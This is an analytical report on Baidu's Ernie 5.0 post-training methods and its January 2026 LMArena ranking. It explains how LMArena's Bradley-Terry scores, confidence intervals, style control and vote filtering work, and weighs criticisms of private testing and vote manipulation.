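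Baidu supports the revision with training curves from Ernie 5.0 itself, in which the first version collapsed early and the revised one trained stably. This is direct evidence that the change helped, but Baidu compared the revised version only with its own failed one. The original IcePop also works token by token and might have been just as stable. Baidu gives no benchmark scores for the two runs, so the effect on the finished model is unknown.

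Evidence for the original IcePop is broader. *Every Step Evolves* found that IcePop raised a 16.8-billion-parameter model's score of 63% on the AIME 2025 competition by over 14%, putting it about 6% ahead of another method of correcting the mismatch. On Ring-1T, the mismatch grew rapidly without IcePop and was much smaller with it.

The Ling Team acknowledges that some mismatch remains, and researchers were still working on the problem in September 2026. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites KPop, a method published in May 2026 that replaces fixed limits with adaptive ones.

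### Questions the model has already mastered

Baidu also attributes entropy collapse to overfitting on easy questions. If the model gets seven of eight answers right, each correct answer still has an advantage of +0.125. Training therefore keeps making those answers more probable, although the model has little left to learn from the question.

To prevent this, Baidu reduces the weight of an answer when the model usually gets the question right and the answer's entropy is low. The weight becomes 1 − α, so with α at 0.8 the answer counts for a fifth as much, and with α at 1 it doesn't count at all. More of each update comes from questions that are still difficult for the model. Baidu does not give the value of α or the thresholds for accuracy and entropy.

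The name "well-learned positive sample mask" implies that the method applies only to correct answers, but the formula has no such condition. Taken literally, the formula would also reduce the weight of confident wrong answers, which the model needs to unlearn. Baidu's software probably includes the condition. Baidu published no comparison of training with and without the mask.

### Partial hints on hard questions

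For questions that the model almost never gets right, Baidu adds the beginning of a worked line of reasoning to the prompt. In its example, the model has to count the ways to join the corners of a regular 24-sided polygon in pairs, using 12 segments of equal length. The hint restates the question and adds that the corners are equally spaced around a circle, and the model has to work out the rest. Baidu doesn't say who or what wrote the reasoning that the hints come from.

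The hints get shorter during training according to the formula

p = p_initial × exp(−γ × t × pass_initial)

Here p is the fraction of the reasoning given to the model, p_initial is the starting fraction, γ sets the speed of the decline, and t is the number of training iterations so far. The last term, pass_initial, is the model's success rate on the question before reinforcement learning.

Baidu does not publish its settings. Suppose that the hint starts at 0.5 and γ is 0.01. After 1,000 iterations, a question with an initial pass rate of 0.2 has an exponent of −0.01 × 1,000 × 0.2 = −2. Since exp(−2) is about 0.135, the fraction falls to 0.5 × 0.135, or about 0.07. A hint from a 2,000-token line of reasoning would shrink from 1,000 tokens to about 135. Other pass rates give very different results:

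| Initial pass rate | Exponent after 1,000 iterations | Fraction still visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | −2 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 0.003 |

At a pass rate of zero, the exponent stays at zero and the formula never withdraws the hint. This could affect many of the hardest questions, because a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail eight attempts in a row about two times in three. Unless Baidu sets a minimum pass rate, the model would always see half the reasoning for a question with a measured pass rate of zero and would never practice starting it alone. Baidu, however, says that the hints gradually give way to "full self-exploration".

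Baidu also calls the method adaptive, but the formula depends only on the initial pass rate and the time elapsed. The hint therefore shrinks on the same schedule whether the model masters a question early or makes no progress on it. Baidu published no test of the model without hints, just as it published none without the buffer or the mask.

### Where the rewards come from

All these methods depend on the scores the answers receive. Baidu says a "unified verifier system" produces accurate and consistent rewards for a wide range of multimodal tasks, and that idle processors in its computing cluster do some of the checking. It does not explain how the verifier works. The system might compare answers with known solutions, run code, use another model to judge them or predict which answer people would prefer. For essays and pictures, the scoring method largely determines what the model learns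 to produce.

Training on human preferences would be particularly relevant to the LMArena ranking, which is based on votes. Ring-1T had a separate stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *Every Step Evolves* lists preference data published by LMArena among its sources. Baidu trained Ernie 4.5 partly with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. When Baidu launched Ernie 5.0, it said outside experts had judged the quality of answers, so human judgments probably played some part in this model too. But Baidu doesn't say whether those judgments served as rewards or whether it used any LMArena data.

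### Training for safe behavior

Baidu filtered unsafe material out of the pre-training data, but its account of post-training doesn't mention teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. By contrast, *Every Step Evolves* lists safety among the aims of Ring-1T's final stage of reinforcement learning.

The technical report's main safety result is a score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests included in a test of voice assistants. Ernie 5.0 scored 98.65 before post-training and 99.23 afterward. The first score left so little room for improvement that the test can't show much about what post-training added.

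Baidu very likely trained Ernie 5.0 for safety at some point, given China's rules for public chatbots and Ernie Bot's earlier refusals to answer political questions. Outsiders can't tell from the technical report whether such refusals in Ernie 5.0 would come from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a separate filter on Baidu's website.

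## How LMArena turns votes into scores, and how far the scores can be trusted

ERNIE-5.0-0110's score of 1,460 comes from blind votes by visitors to LMArena. LMArena fits a statistical model to such votes, corrects for some known biases and publishes the result as a ranking.

### From a prompt to a vote

LMArena sends a visitor's request to two models and shows the answers side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The website reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to LMArena's *FAQ*, a vote doesn't count toward the ranking if the visitor already knows the names, which excludes votes from the mode where visitors pick the models.

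Visitors write their own requests, so developers can't train a model on a fixed list of questions. In December 2024, about 75% of each day's prompts were new, according to *LMArena*, a profile of the company (Zhang, 2025). By September 2025, the website had collected more than 3.5 million votes on over 400 models.

LMArena's voters are not a representative sample of the public. Its founders expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the website under its original name. Of the conversations behind the first 240,000 votes, 77% were in English and only 5% in Chinese.

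### From votes to scores

Counting wins would favor a model that happened to face weak opponents. LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs. It gives each model a single score and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where A and B are the two scores. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is 0.562, the probability is 1/1.562, or 64%.

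| Lead in points | Predicted share of votes for the leader |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 30 | 54.3% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A single user would therefore barely notice a 10-point lead. Even with a 100-point lead, the higher-ranked model loses more than a third of its comparisons.

To find the scores, the software looks for the set of numbers that makes the actual votes most probable. With only two models, if A won 60 of 100 votes, the best estimate of the gap between their scores would be 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or 70 points. With hundreds of models, the software adjusts all the scores together, so it can also compare models that were never paired in a vote. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should win 76% of its comparisons with C. This assumes that a single score is enough to describe each model, and the prediction could be wrong if C were unusually good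 at the questions A handles badly.

Ties count as half a win for each side, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), so 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties would also give a gap of 70 points. "Both are bad" presumably counts as a tie, since the paper's LMArena data has only three outcomes.

Adding 500 points to every score would not change any of the predictions, so LMArena has to fix the scale by choosing a reference point. Huang and colleagues report that it set one older model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 1,114. A score of 1,460 therefore has meaning only in relation to the other scores on the same leaderboard.

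### Margins of error and ranks

A different group of visitors would have produced slightly different scores. LMArena shows this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated to contain the true score about 95% of the time. The range extends roughly two standard errors (the typical size of the error due to chance) on either side of the score.

For a model with closely matched opponents, the standard error is roughly 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. This estimate ignores ties and treats the opponents' scores as known. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points and the interval is about ±22. The interval narrows to ±11 with 4,000 votes and to about ±7 with 10,000. LMArena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard, and most models have more.

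These intervals often overlap. Under the rule Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its ranking software, gives example scores from 2025. These scores seem to use a different baseline from the public leaderboard, so only the gaps between them are informative. The last column applies the rule to these examples.

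| Model | Score | 95% interval | Position by score | Rank by interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,124 | 1,118 to 1,131 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1,098 | 1,082 to 1,114 | 2 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1,093 | 1,078 to 1,108 | 3 | 2 |
| o3 | 1,079 | 1,073 to 1,086 | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4o, March version | 1,078 | 1,071 to 1,085 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May preview | 1,075 | 1,065 to 1,085 | 6 | 2 |

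Five models share second place, although their scores differ by up to 23 points. By March 2026, LMArena's help page listed a rank and a "rank spread", the range of positions consistent with the intervals. News reports usually give only one position.

However, the difference between two models' scores can be statistically significant even when their intervals overlap. If both scores have an interval of ±10, the intervals overlap until the scores are 20 points apart. But a gap of 15 points would already be significant, because the two scores are unlikely to both be far off in opposite directions.

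### Adjusting for style and subject

Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang adjusted the scores for length and for formatting such as headings and lists, and the ranking changed (*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*). They were responding to users who wondered why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low.

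LMArena calls the adjustment style control. It adds a term to the formula to account for the difference in style between the two answers, and estimates from the votes how many points that difference is worth. If A appears to lead B by 30 points, but usually writes longer answers and the extra length is worth 20 points, A's adjusted lead is 10 points. In August 2025, LMArena announced in its changelog an exception for the search leaderboard, which suggests that style control was the default for text by then.

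Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. They warned that the method relies on observation rather than experiment, so a cheerful tone might go together with better answers. Length raises the same problem, because some answers are long because they contain more useful information, and adjusting for length may take away points the model deserved.

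LMArena also calculates separate scores for different kinds of prompt. In November 2025 it added eight occupational categories, such as law and government, and an "Expert" category for the most demanding 5.5% of prompts. Separate scores can reveal large differences that an overall score hides. When Chiang and colleagues had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts per subject, GPT-4 won 97% of the time on game programming but only 53% on movie recommendations.

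Category scores are less precise than the overall score because they are based on fewer votes. A category with 5.5% of a model's votes has an interval about four times as wide, so ±7 points overall becomes about ±30 in that category.

### Which votes count

LMArena discards some votes before it calculates the scores. Since July 2025 it has limited how often the most common prompts can count, which removes about 10% of votes. It also removes conversations in which the user tries to identify a model, for instance by asking its name. These make up less than 4%. In September 2025 it added a filter for users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

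On January 13, 2026, the day before it listed ERNIE-5.0-0110, LMArena began applying its filters more consistently across all votes. It reported only minimal changes in the rankings but said scores based on few votes might move more.

It is hard to say how many bad votes get through. Chiang and colleagues tested an early detection method on 25 suspicious users, who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts, and 25 ordinary users. At its stricter setting, the method caught 13 of the 25 suspicious users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. LMArena has not published comparable results for its newer filter.

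In May 2026, LMArena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. It found that these votes favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. It now corrects for both biases. The change came too late to affect the January ranking, but it makes that ranking harder to compare with later ones.

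### Who pays for the ranking

LMArena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. According to Zhang, it raised $100 million the following month, and its main customers include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They pay LMArena to evaluate their models, including unreleased ones. In January 2026, LMArena raised another $150 million at a valuation of about $1.7 billion.

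The industry also supported the original research project. Chiang and colleagues thank Google and Microsoft, among others, for support, and name the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as a sponsor.

LMArena has a conflict of interest because it depends on income from companies that want to rank highly. None of the critics discussed below presents evidence that LMArena has altered a score for a customer, and a ranking that people considered rigged would be worth little to anyone. LMArena publishes its ranking software and says that anyone can audit the leaderboard with public data. But it releases only a fraction of the votes, so outsiders can check the method but not recalculate the full ranking.

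### Why the best of several results is too high

Many of the criticisms concern developers who test several versions of a model and publish only one. This can inflate a score even if all the versions are equally good.

Suppose a developer submits four identical copies of a model with a true score of 1,400 and a standard error of 10 points. On average, the four scores from lowest to highest would be about 1,390, 1,397, 1,403 and 1,410. If the developer publishes only the highest, it overstates the model's true score by about 10 points, or one standard error, on average. Each copy has an even chance of scoring above 1,400, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 94%.

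The inflation grows slowly with the number of copies and shrinks as votes accumulate. The table uses the rough standard-error formula given earlier.

| Equal copies tested | Expected inflation in standard errors | In points, with 1,000 votes each | In points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 11 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
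| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Votes cast after the selection gradually correct the error. If the chosen copy collects 3,000 more votes after its first 3,000, the inflation should halve.

In practice the versions usually differ, so the developer also benefits from picking one that voters really prefer. That gain is permanent because it reflects a real difference between the models.

### Private testing and the Llama 4 case

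Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) brought the practice to wide attention in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They collected LMArena comparisons from January to March 2025 and identified 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard, all before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories and concluded that only a few favored companies knew they could test many versions at once.

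To measure the effect, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer exploits ordinary noise by publishing the luckier result. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is about twice its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference as well as luck.

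The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena replied in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that this choice determined the result. It also said they had confused luck with real differences between versions, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

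In LMArena's own simulation, based on real votes, 50 tests with 3,000 votes each inflated the score by about 11 points. The rough calculation above gives 14, so luck alone could plausibly account for LMArena's figure. But 11 points can still matter in a close ranking, as in the 2025 example, where subtracting them from o3's score would have moved it from fourth to eighth.

LMArena also rejected the charge of favoritism. It said its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as it had capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. Most of the senior researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. The programmer Simon Willison found LMArena's first reply disappointing because it didn't address companies' ability to withdraw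 weaker versions without publishing their scores.

The Llama 4 release in April 2025 exposed a different problem, which is that an accurate score can mislead people if it belongs to a different model from the one they can use. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that did well on LMArena was not the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version and changed its rules.

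LMArena has since tightened some of its rules. It now applies the "preliminary" label to every model it tested anonymously before release, though it first proposed the label only for cases where more than 10 versions were tested in parallel. A developer that wants a score before the public release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the tested one.

The policy changed again during 2026. The April 30 version let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A later version omits this permission and requires that models be available to the "global public", which could matter for models sold mainly in one country.

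Singh and colleagues mainly recommended that LMArena publish the results of every private test and set a strict public limit on how many versions a developer can test at a time, such as three. LMArena adopted neither recommendation. Developers can still test several versions and receive the results privately. The public doesn't see the number of tests or the discarded scores, so an outsider can't calculate how much private testing raised a particular model's score.

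### Unequal access to the votes

Private tests also give developers data, because LMArena shares conversations with them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the website, while 83 open-weight models combined had received less than a third.

Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data to test whether training on LMArena data helps. When the share of LMArena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its results on other tasks improved little. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't directly measure human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and LMArena rankings, which makes some benefit on LMArena likely, though probably not of the same size.

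"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, while LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. Retiring a model can make scores less reliable because it leaves fewer common opponents through which to compare old and new models. LMArena promised to mark retired models more clearly, and its policy now refers to a public list of them.

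### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Huang and colleagues had to remove only two of 57,477 LMArena votes to change which model ranked first. One version of GPT-4 dropped to second, and another took first place.

In the two votes, the version that had been second lost to Vicuna-13b and Stripedhyena-nous-7b, which ranked only 43rd and 45th. Unexpected losses like these carry extra weight in the Bradley-Terry model. If a language model has a predicted 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score almost twice as much as a loss to an equal opponent.

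| Ranking | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, text | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| LMArena, vision | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| LMArena, search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench, the most stable of these, uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges.

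Huang and colleagues used a search method to pick the most influential votes, and removing two votes at random would almost never swap the top two models. They also found that the closer two scores are, the fewer votes it takes to reverse their order. The two-vote result mainly confirms that the top two models were practically tied, which confidence intervals are supposed to show. However, in some of the rankings they studied, a model that the intervals placed alone in first lost that position after they removed a small share of votes. The intervals account for chance, but not for a few unusual or dishonest votes.

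### Deliberate manipulation

A few votes can affect the ranking, so a dishonest developer has a reason to add some. According to Huang and colleagues, Min and others found that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the ranking. A related study found that an attacker could accurately identify which model had written an anonymous answer, then always vote for or against that model. That study's researchers, who included all three of LMArena's founders, proposed logins, limits on how fast people can vote and better detection of malicious votes.

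Careless voters can have a similar effect. Huang and colleagues describe another study in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

LMArena's filters should stop the crudest attacks, such as asking a model who made it or voting at random from one account. They are less likely to stop someone who recognizes a model by its writing style and votes normally most of the time. These studies show that manipulation is possible, but they don't show that any company has done it.

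### Whether voters reward the right answers

Voters may also choose the wrong answer in good faith. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji had judges rate deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The experiment did not use LMArena votes, but visitors to LMArena have even less reason to check facts, since nobody pays them to.

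Chiang and colleagues compared LMArena votes with the judgments of graduate students who spent three to five minutes checking each pair of answers. The voters agreed with the students 73% to 83% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues took this as validation of the votes.

The comparison was easy, however, because every pair included GPT-4 Turbo and a clearly weaker model, and both groups usually preferred GPT-4 Turbo. If the voters and the students had chosen independently, each favoring GPT-4 Turbo as often as they actually did, they would still have agreed about 67% to 75% of the time, ignoring ties. The votes therefore contained some information about quality, but the high agreement doesn't show that voters can reliably tell which of two strong models is right.

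Surge AI was much harsher, disagreeing with 52% of the 500 LMArena votes it checked. In one example, voters preferred an answer that invented a line of dialogue from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells human evaluations of AI, so it benefits from doubts about free ones, and some of its disagreements may be matters of taste. The error rate probably depends heavily on the kind of question, and neither figure should be applied to the whole leaderboard.

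Style control partly addresses this problem. It can remove the average advantage of long answers and bullet points, but it can't correct for a confident false statement written in plain prose. The Expert category may help more, if people who ask difficult questions are better at judging the answers.

### What votes can and cannot measure

A vote-based ranking directly measures which answers to their own questions LMArena's visitors prefer. This makes it useful for tasks that have no answer key, such as explaining an idea or writing a letter, and it covers far more subjects than most fixed tests. With enough votes, it can also detect differences too small for any single user to notice.

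An LMArena score measures preference only in comparison with other models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million LMArena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that appeared often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among voters who chose a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes stayed flat.

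People evidently expected more as AI improved, but this didn't change which model they preferred. The result supports LMArena's reliance on comparisons. It also means a customer can't tell from a high score whether a model is good enough for a job, since the best of several inadequate models would still rank first.

The ranking is a poor guide to qualities that voters can't see in a short conversation. A voter who asks for a contract summary, for example, probably won't notice a missing clause. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that the ranking assesses helpfulness but not safety, and that requests to a chat website may differ from those in professional use. Text votes also don't measure how well a model draws pictures or understands speech, so the text ranking covers only part of what Baidu claims Ernie 5.0 can do.

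## What the January 2026 ranking showed

LMArena added ERNIE-5.0-0110 to its text leaderboard on January 14, 2026. The next day it ranked eighth with 1,460 points. The leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, was about 29 points ahead, which means voters comparing the two would choose Ernie about 46% of the time.

### The models above it

*2026 AI Model Leaderboards* (AI Info Trend, 2026) lists the top five text models of early 2026. The list is undated, but it includes Gemini 3 Flash, which LMArena added on December 17. It omits Claude Opus 4.6, which LMArena added on February 6 and which would almost certainly have made the top five. The scores therefore come from within about a month of January 15 and should be close to that day's.

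| Position | Model | Company | Score | Lead over Ernie | Predicted share of votes against Ernie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1,489 | 29 | 54.2% |
| 2 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | xAI | 1,477 | 17 | 52.4% |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 1,471 | 11 | 51.6% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking | Anthropic | 1,468 | 8 | 51.2% |
| 5 | Grok 4.1 | xAI | 1,467 | 7 | 51.0% |
| 8 | ERNIE-5.0-0110 | Baidu | 1,460 | | |

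"Thinking" marks a reasoning version. The models in sixth and seventh place must have scored between 1,460 and 1,467. One of them was probably the standard version of Claude Opus 4.5, which was above both Grok 4.1 models in LMArena's text ranking of November 22, 2026.

These differences are small for anyone using the models. Someone who asked Gemini 3 Pro and Ernie the same 24 questions could expect to prefer Gemini's answer 13 times and Ernie's 11 times. The split between Ernie and Grok 4.1 would be almost even.

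### Which positions the votes can separate

AI CERTs' *ERNIE-5.0 cracks global top-10 leaderboard* reports that Ernie's score came from 4,813 votes and had a margin of ±9, giving a range of 1,451 to 1,469. The article has several faults. It dates the ranking to January 12, two days before LMArena listed the model. It lists a "Gemini Ultra" among the leaders and puts OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (High) first, with 1,534 points. A disclaimer at the end says that AI may have written some of the content.

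Its figures for Ernie are more believable. The score and position match those in The Decoder, and the interval fits the number of votes. The rough formula for standard errors gives a margin of about ±10 for 4,813 votes, which is slightly too wide because the formula ignores ties.

Gemini 3 Pro had more than 25,000 votes, enough for a margin of about ±4, so its lead over Ernie was very unlikely to be due to chance. For the other models, a margin of ±7 is a reasonable guess, since it corresponds to about 10,000 votes. With Ernie's margin of ±9, the smallest statistically significant gap would then be √(9² + 7²), or about 11 points. On these assumptions, Ernie was also clearly behind Grok 4.1 Thinking. The gap to Gemini 3 Flash was borderline, and the gaps to Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking and Grok 4.1 could easily have been due to chance.

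The same uncertainty applies to the models below Ernie. Any that scored above about 1,449 might have been as good as Ernie. One of these was probably Baidu's own December preview, which had scored 1,451. Based on the votes, ERNIE-5.0-0110 could rank anywhere from about third to just outside the top ten.

Ernie's position also depends on the ranking rule. Under LMArena's older rule, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. Gemini 3 Pro's interval was above Ernie's, and Grok 4.1 Thinking's was too if it had more than about 7,200 votes. Gemini 3 Flash would have needed more than 115,000 votes for its interval to be above Ernie's. Ernie would therefore have ranked second or third under that rule, so "eighth" must be its position by score alone.

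### The rivals it matched or beat

The Decoder wrote that Ernie was level with GPT-5.1 (High) and ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. "High" is the setting at which OpenAI's model reasons longest. By then, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released newer flagship models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most useful of these for judging Ernie's progress, because it led the text ranking in early November. Aigazine, a technology news site, gave its score then as 1,452. If that score had not changed by January, Ernie led it by 8 points, which predicts that Ernie would win 51% of the votes between them and is too small a lead to be significant. So Baidu had roughly caught up with the model that LMArena's voters had ranked first two months earlier, but by then Google had moved about 37 points further on.

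GPT-5.2 (High), OpenAI's newest model, was not in the top five in early 2026, and by November it ranked below both GPT-5.1 (High) and ERNIE-5.0-0110. The ranking reflects voters' preferences, so Baidu's model could rank above OpenAI's latest without being better at difficult work, as the results in mathematics suggest.

The next-highest Chinese model, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7, had joined the text leaderboard on December 31. If AI CERTs is right that Ernie was the only Chinese model in the top ten, GLM-4.7 ranked outside it. The size of Ernie's lead in the January ranking is harder to judge than the order of the two models, but GLM-4.7 was still below Ernie in November, by ten places.

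### Second place in mathematics

Ernie did better in LMArena's mathematics category, where only GPT-5.2 (High) ranked above it. According to AI CERTs, Ernie scored 1,487, with a margin of ±32, based on 315 votes. Those votes were about 6.5% of Ernie's total.

The interval runs from 1,455 to 1,519, and its 64-point width is more than twice the gap between first and eighth place in the overall ranking. Another model with the same margin would have to score about 45 points higher or lower than Ernie for the difference to be significant. Several models may have been just as good as Ernie at mathematics, and a few dozen more votes could have changed its position.

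Ernie's mathematics score is also higher than its overall score, but the two come from separate rankings, so the difference doesn't show that mathematics was its best subject. Its rank of second in mathematics, compared with eighth overall, is better evidence of a relative strength.

GPT-5.2 (High) led in mathematics but did not reach the overall top five. Most LMArena visitors ask about other things, and a model that reasons carefully through a proof may write a less appealing travel plan or cover letter.

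Pandaily reported that the December preview also outperformed Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 on creative writing and complex instructions. Pandaily gave no category scores or vote counts, so the differences may have been a few points.

### The scores of the different versions

ERNIE-5.0-0110 was the fourth text version of Ernie 5.0 on LMArena. Press reports gave scores for three of the four when they were new. The last column gives their positions in LMArena's November 2026 ranking, which includes many later models.

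| Version | Leaderboard | Date of listing | Score when new | Votes | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.0-Preview-1022 | Text | November 7, 2025 | 1,432 ± 13 | 2,132 | 143 |
| ERNIE-5.0-Preview-1120 | Vision | November 21, 2025 | – | – | – |
| ERNIE-5.0-Preview-1103 | Text | December 9, 2025 | – | – | – |
| ERNIE-5.0-Preview-1203 | Text | December 22, 2025 | 1,451 | – | 89 |
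| ERNIE-5.0-Preview-1220 | Vision | January 7, 2026 | – | – | – |
| ERNIE-5.0-0110 | Text | January 14, 2026 | 1,460 ± 9 | 4,813 | 94 |

LMArena ranks the vision versions on a separate leaderboard with its own scale. Pandaily wrote in December that Ernie 5.0 was the best Chinese model at visual understanding, on a par with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 (High). That claim must have been about version 1120, because LMArena had not yet listed 1220.

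Version 1120 was some way behind the leader on the vision leaderboard. AI Info Trend lists the top five models, all from Google or OpenAI, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 1,299 points and the fifth at 1,249. If version 1120 was still in the ranking, it had at most 1,249 points, and voters would prefer Gemini 3 Pro's answer at least 57% of the time. That gap is larger than the one between Gemini 3 Pro and Ernie on text.

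### Why Ernie rose in score but fell in rank

The first text version, 1022, entered the ranking in November as joint second in the world. ERNIE-5.0-0110 scored 28 points more but ranked eighth. The two positions were calculated differently.

In November, according to Aigazine, Claude and GPT models scored between 1,436 and 1,448, all above Ernie's 1,432, so Ernie was not second by score alone. But its confidence interval reached up to 1,445, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro was likely to have an interval wholly above that. A model with 1,448 points would have needed more than 50,000 votes for its interval to be narrow enough. Under LMArena's older rule, having only one model's interval wholly above its own gave Ernie a share of second place.

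Ernie also faced stronger rivals, as LMArena had added all five of the early 2026 leaders after listing version 1022. Baidu had improved its model, raising its score from 1,432 in November to 1,460, but the leading score rose from 1,452 to 1,489. The gap to first place therefore grew from 20 points to 29.

### How far selection could explain the rise

Testing several versions and publishing the best can inflate a score. Baidu tested at least four, but these were public entries, and version 1022 stayed on the leaderboard with its lower score.

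Luck alone does not explain the whole 28-point rise, from 1,432 in October to 1,460 in January. The January version, ERNIE-5.0-0110, had a standard error of about 4.6 points. If all four text versions had been equally good and had received as many votes as it did, the highest score would have been about 5 points too high on average. The margins of error for the October and January scores, ±13 and ±9, together allow for a difference of about 16 points by chance, so the January version was very probably better liked than the October one.

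Ernie 5.0's score rose 9 points, from 1,451 for the December preview to 1,460 in January. If the preview had a margin of error similar to ERNIE-5.0-0110's, a gap of up to 13 points could be due to chance.

Baidu may also have tested versions that never appeared on the leaderboard, though there is no evidence of how many, if any. Choosing the best of ten equally good versions, each with as many votes as ERNIE-5.0-0110, would add about 7 points through luck, and choosing the best of 50 would add about 10. Subtracting 7 points gives a score of 1,453, which would still be far above the October version's but might well have been outside the top ten.

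Baidu could also have improved Ernie 5.0's ranking by picking a version that voters really preferred, or by training on LMArena conversations. Such gains may carry over only partly to tasks that are rare on LMArena.

LMArena changed its vote filtering the day before ERNIE-5.0-0110 appeared, which complicates comparisons between scores from different dates. Ernie can still be compared with Gemini 3 Pro, because both were scored the same way in the January 15 ranking. The scores of 1,432 and 1,451 predate the change, so the new filtering could account for a point or two of the rise.

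### Errors in the press

On December 24, 2025, Pandaily wrongly reported that version 1203 had taken first place and become the first Chinese model to lead the world. By then LMArena had listed all five models that led the text ranking in early 2026, and the lowest of them had 1,467 points, 16 more than Ernie's 1,451. The preview would not have led even in early November, when Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,452.

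The report probably misstated first place among Chinese models as first place overall. Its claim that the preview surpassed GPT-5.2 has more support, since version 1203 ranks 19 places above GPT-5.2 (High) in the November 2026 ranking.

GPT-5.2 (High) had been on LMArena's public leaderboards for a month when Ernie came second to it in mathematics. LMArena's changelog lists GPT-5.2 (High) on the web development leaderboard from December 11 and on the text leaderboard from December 16. Some coverage of the mathematics result nonetheless described it as unreleased, which made Ernie seem to be the best model that people could use for mathematics.

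Such claims have been easier to check since LMArena released its past rankings in 2026 as the *Arena Leaderboard Dataset*, which gives each entry's publication date and category. The dataset covers only published leaderboards, so it shows who ranked first on a given day but not how many versions a company tested privately.

### What happened as votes accumulated

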